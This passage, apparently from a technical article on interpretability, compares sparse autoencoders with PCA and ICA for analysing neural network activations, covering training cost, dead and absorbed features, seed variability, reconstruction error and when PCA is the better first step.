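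Training a small SAE takes little compute. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on 5 to 50 million vectors in under an hour on one graphics processor. Covering a large model takes far more. According to Liu and Han, Gemma Scope required about 20 pebibytes of stored activations, more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, and hundreds of SAEs, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Anyone who wants to study a new model or a layer without a public SAE has to train one.

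Training an SAE also involves more choices than PCA, including the number of features, how many can be active at once and how to keep them in use. Barez and colleagues note in their survey that 10% to 50% of the features in a poorly tuned SAE may rarely or never activate. The neutrino SAE had 286 such dead features until the researchers added a loss term that revived them. Cunningham and colleagues found that accuracy fell smoothly as they made their SAEs sparser, with no obvious point at which to stop.

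Even with fixed settings, the random numbers that start the training affect the result. Barez and colleagues report that two runs on the same data often share fewer than half of their features. Common features with a clear meaning tend to reappear more consistently than rare ones. In the neutrino study, for example, a feature for bright, clean events appeared in all four training runs and passed all the researchers' checks in three, but the feature for auxiliary pulses passed in only one.

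When the directions in a dictionary are far from perpendicular, several different sparse combinations can produce the same activation vector, so the data may not determine a single correct dictionary. Barez and colleagues recommend treating sparse autoencoder (SAE) features as one approximate description among several. PCA avoids most of this ambiguity because its solution is unique except for the signs of components and ties in variance, but its components are not necessarily meaningful.

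The activity penalty can also distort features that have a clear meaning. Suppose one feature responds to words that start with S and another to the word "short". The SAE can reduce activity by using only the "short" feature for that word and building part of the "starts with S" direction into it. The general feature then fails to activate on "short", even though it should. Barez and colleagues call this absorption. A larger SAE may also split one feature into several narrower ones. This can be helpful if it separates river banks from investment banks, but is less helpful if it only produces detectors for individual tokens.

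Finally, an SAE leaves a reconstruction error. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with their SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. The neutrino SAE was much more accurate. It captured 99.4% of the variance, and its reconstructions changed the predicted direction by an average of 0.65 degrees.

### When to start with PCA

PCA is a better first step when there is little data. The training photographs of one ImageNet class are enough to estimate the leading components of that class's activations, but they yield far fewer activation vectors than the millions that Cunningham and colleagues used to train their SAEs.

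It is also better when the contributions have to add up. If an SAE reconstructs a vector as x̂ and leaves an error e, a class logit is

f(x) = wᵀx̂ + wᵀe + b

The term wᵀe belongs to no feature, and it can be large even if e is small, because w may point in the same direction as e. This term disappears when all principal components are kept.

PCA also quickly shows whether massive activations dominate a layer and how many directions the rest of the variance occupies, which is useful to know before training an SAE. If the principal components are hard to interpret, ICA is the natural next step, since it can start from the same components and did better than PCA in every language-model comparison above. An SAE is worth the extra computation when the aim is to list many specific features, especially if there may be more of them than neurons.

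PCA can also be useful after an SAE. Shafran and colleagues point out that a dictionary splits a curved or multi-dimensional concept across many directions without showing that they belong together. Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week as equally spaced points on a circle. An SAE could give each day its own feature, but the list of features would not show the order of the days. Someone who suspects that the features are related can rebuild the activation vectors from those seven alone and run PCA on the results. Two components will then account for all the variance, and a plot of the scores will show the days in order around the circle.

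The two components have equal variances, so the directions of their axes are arbitrary, but rotating the axes doesn't change the circle's shape. PCA on the original activations might not reveal the circle at all, because the days of the week may account for only a tiny share of the variance in ordinary text.
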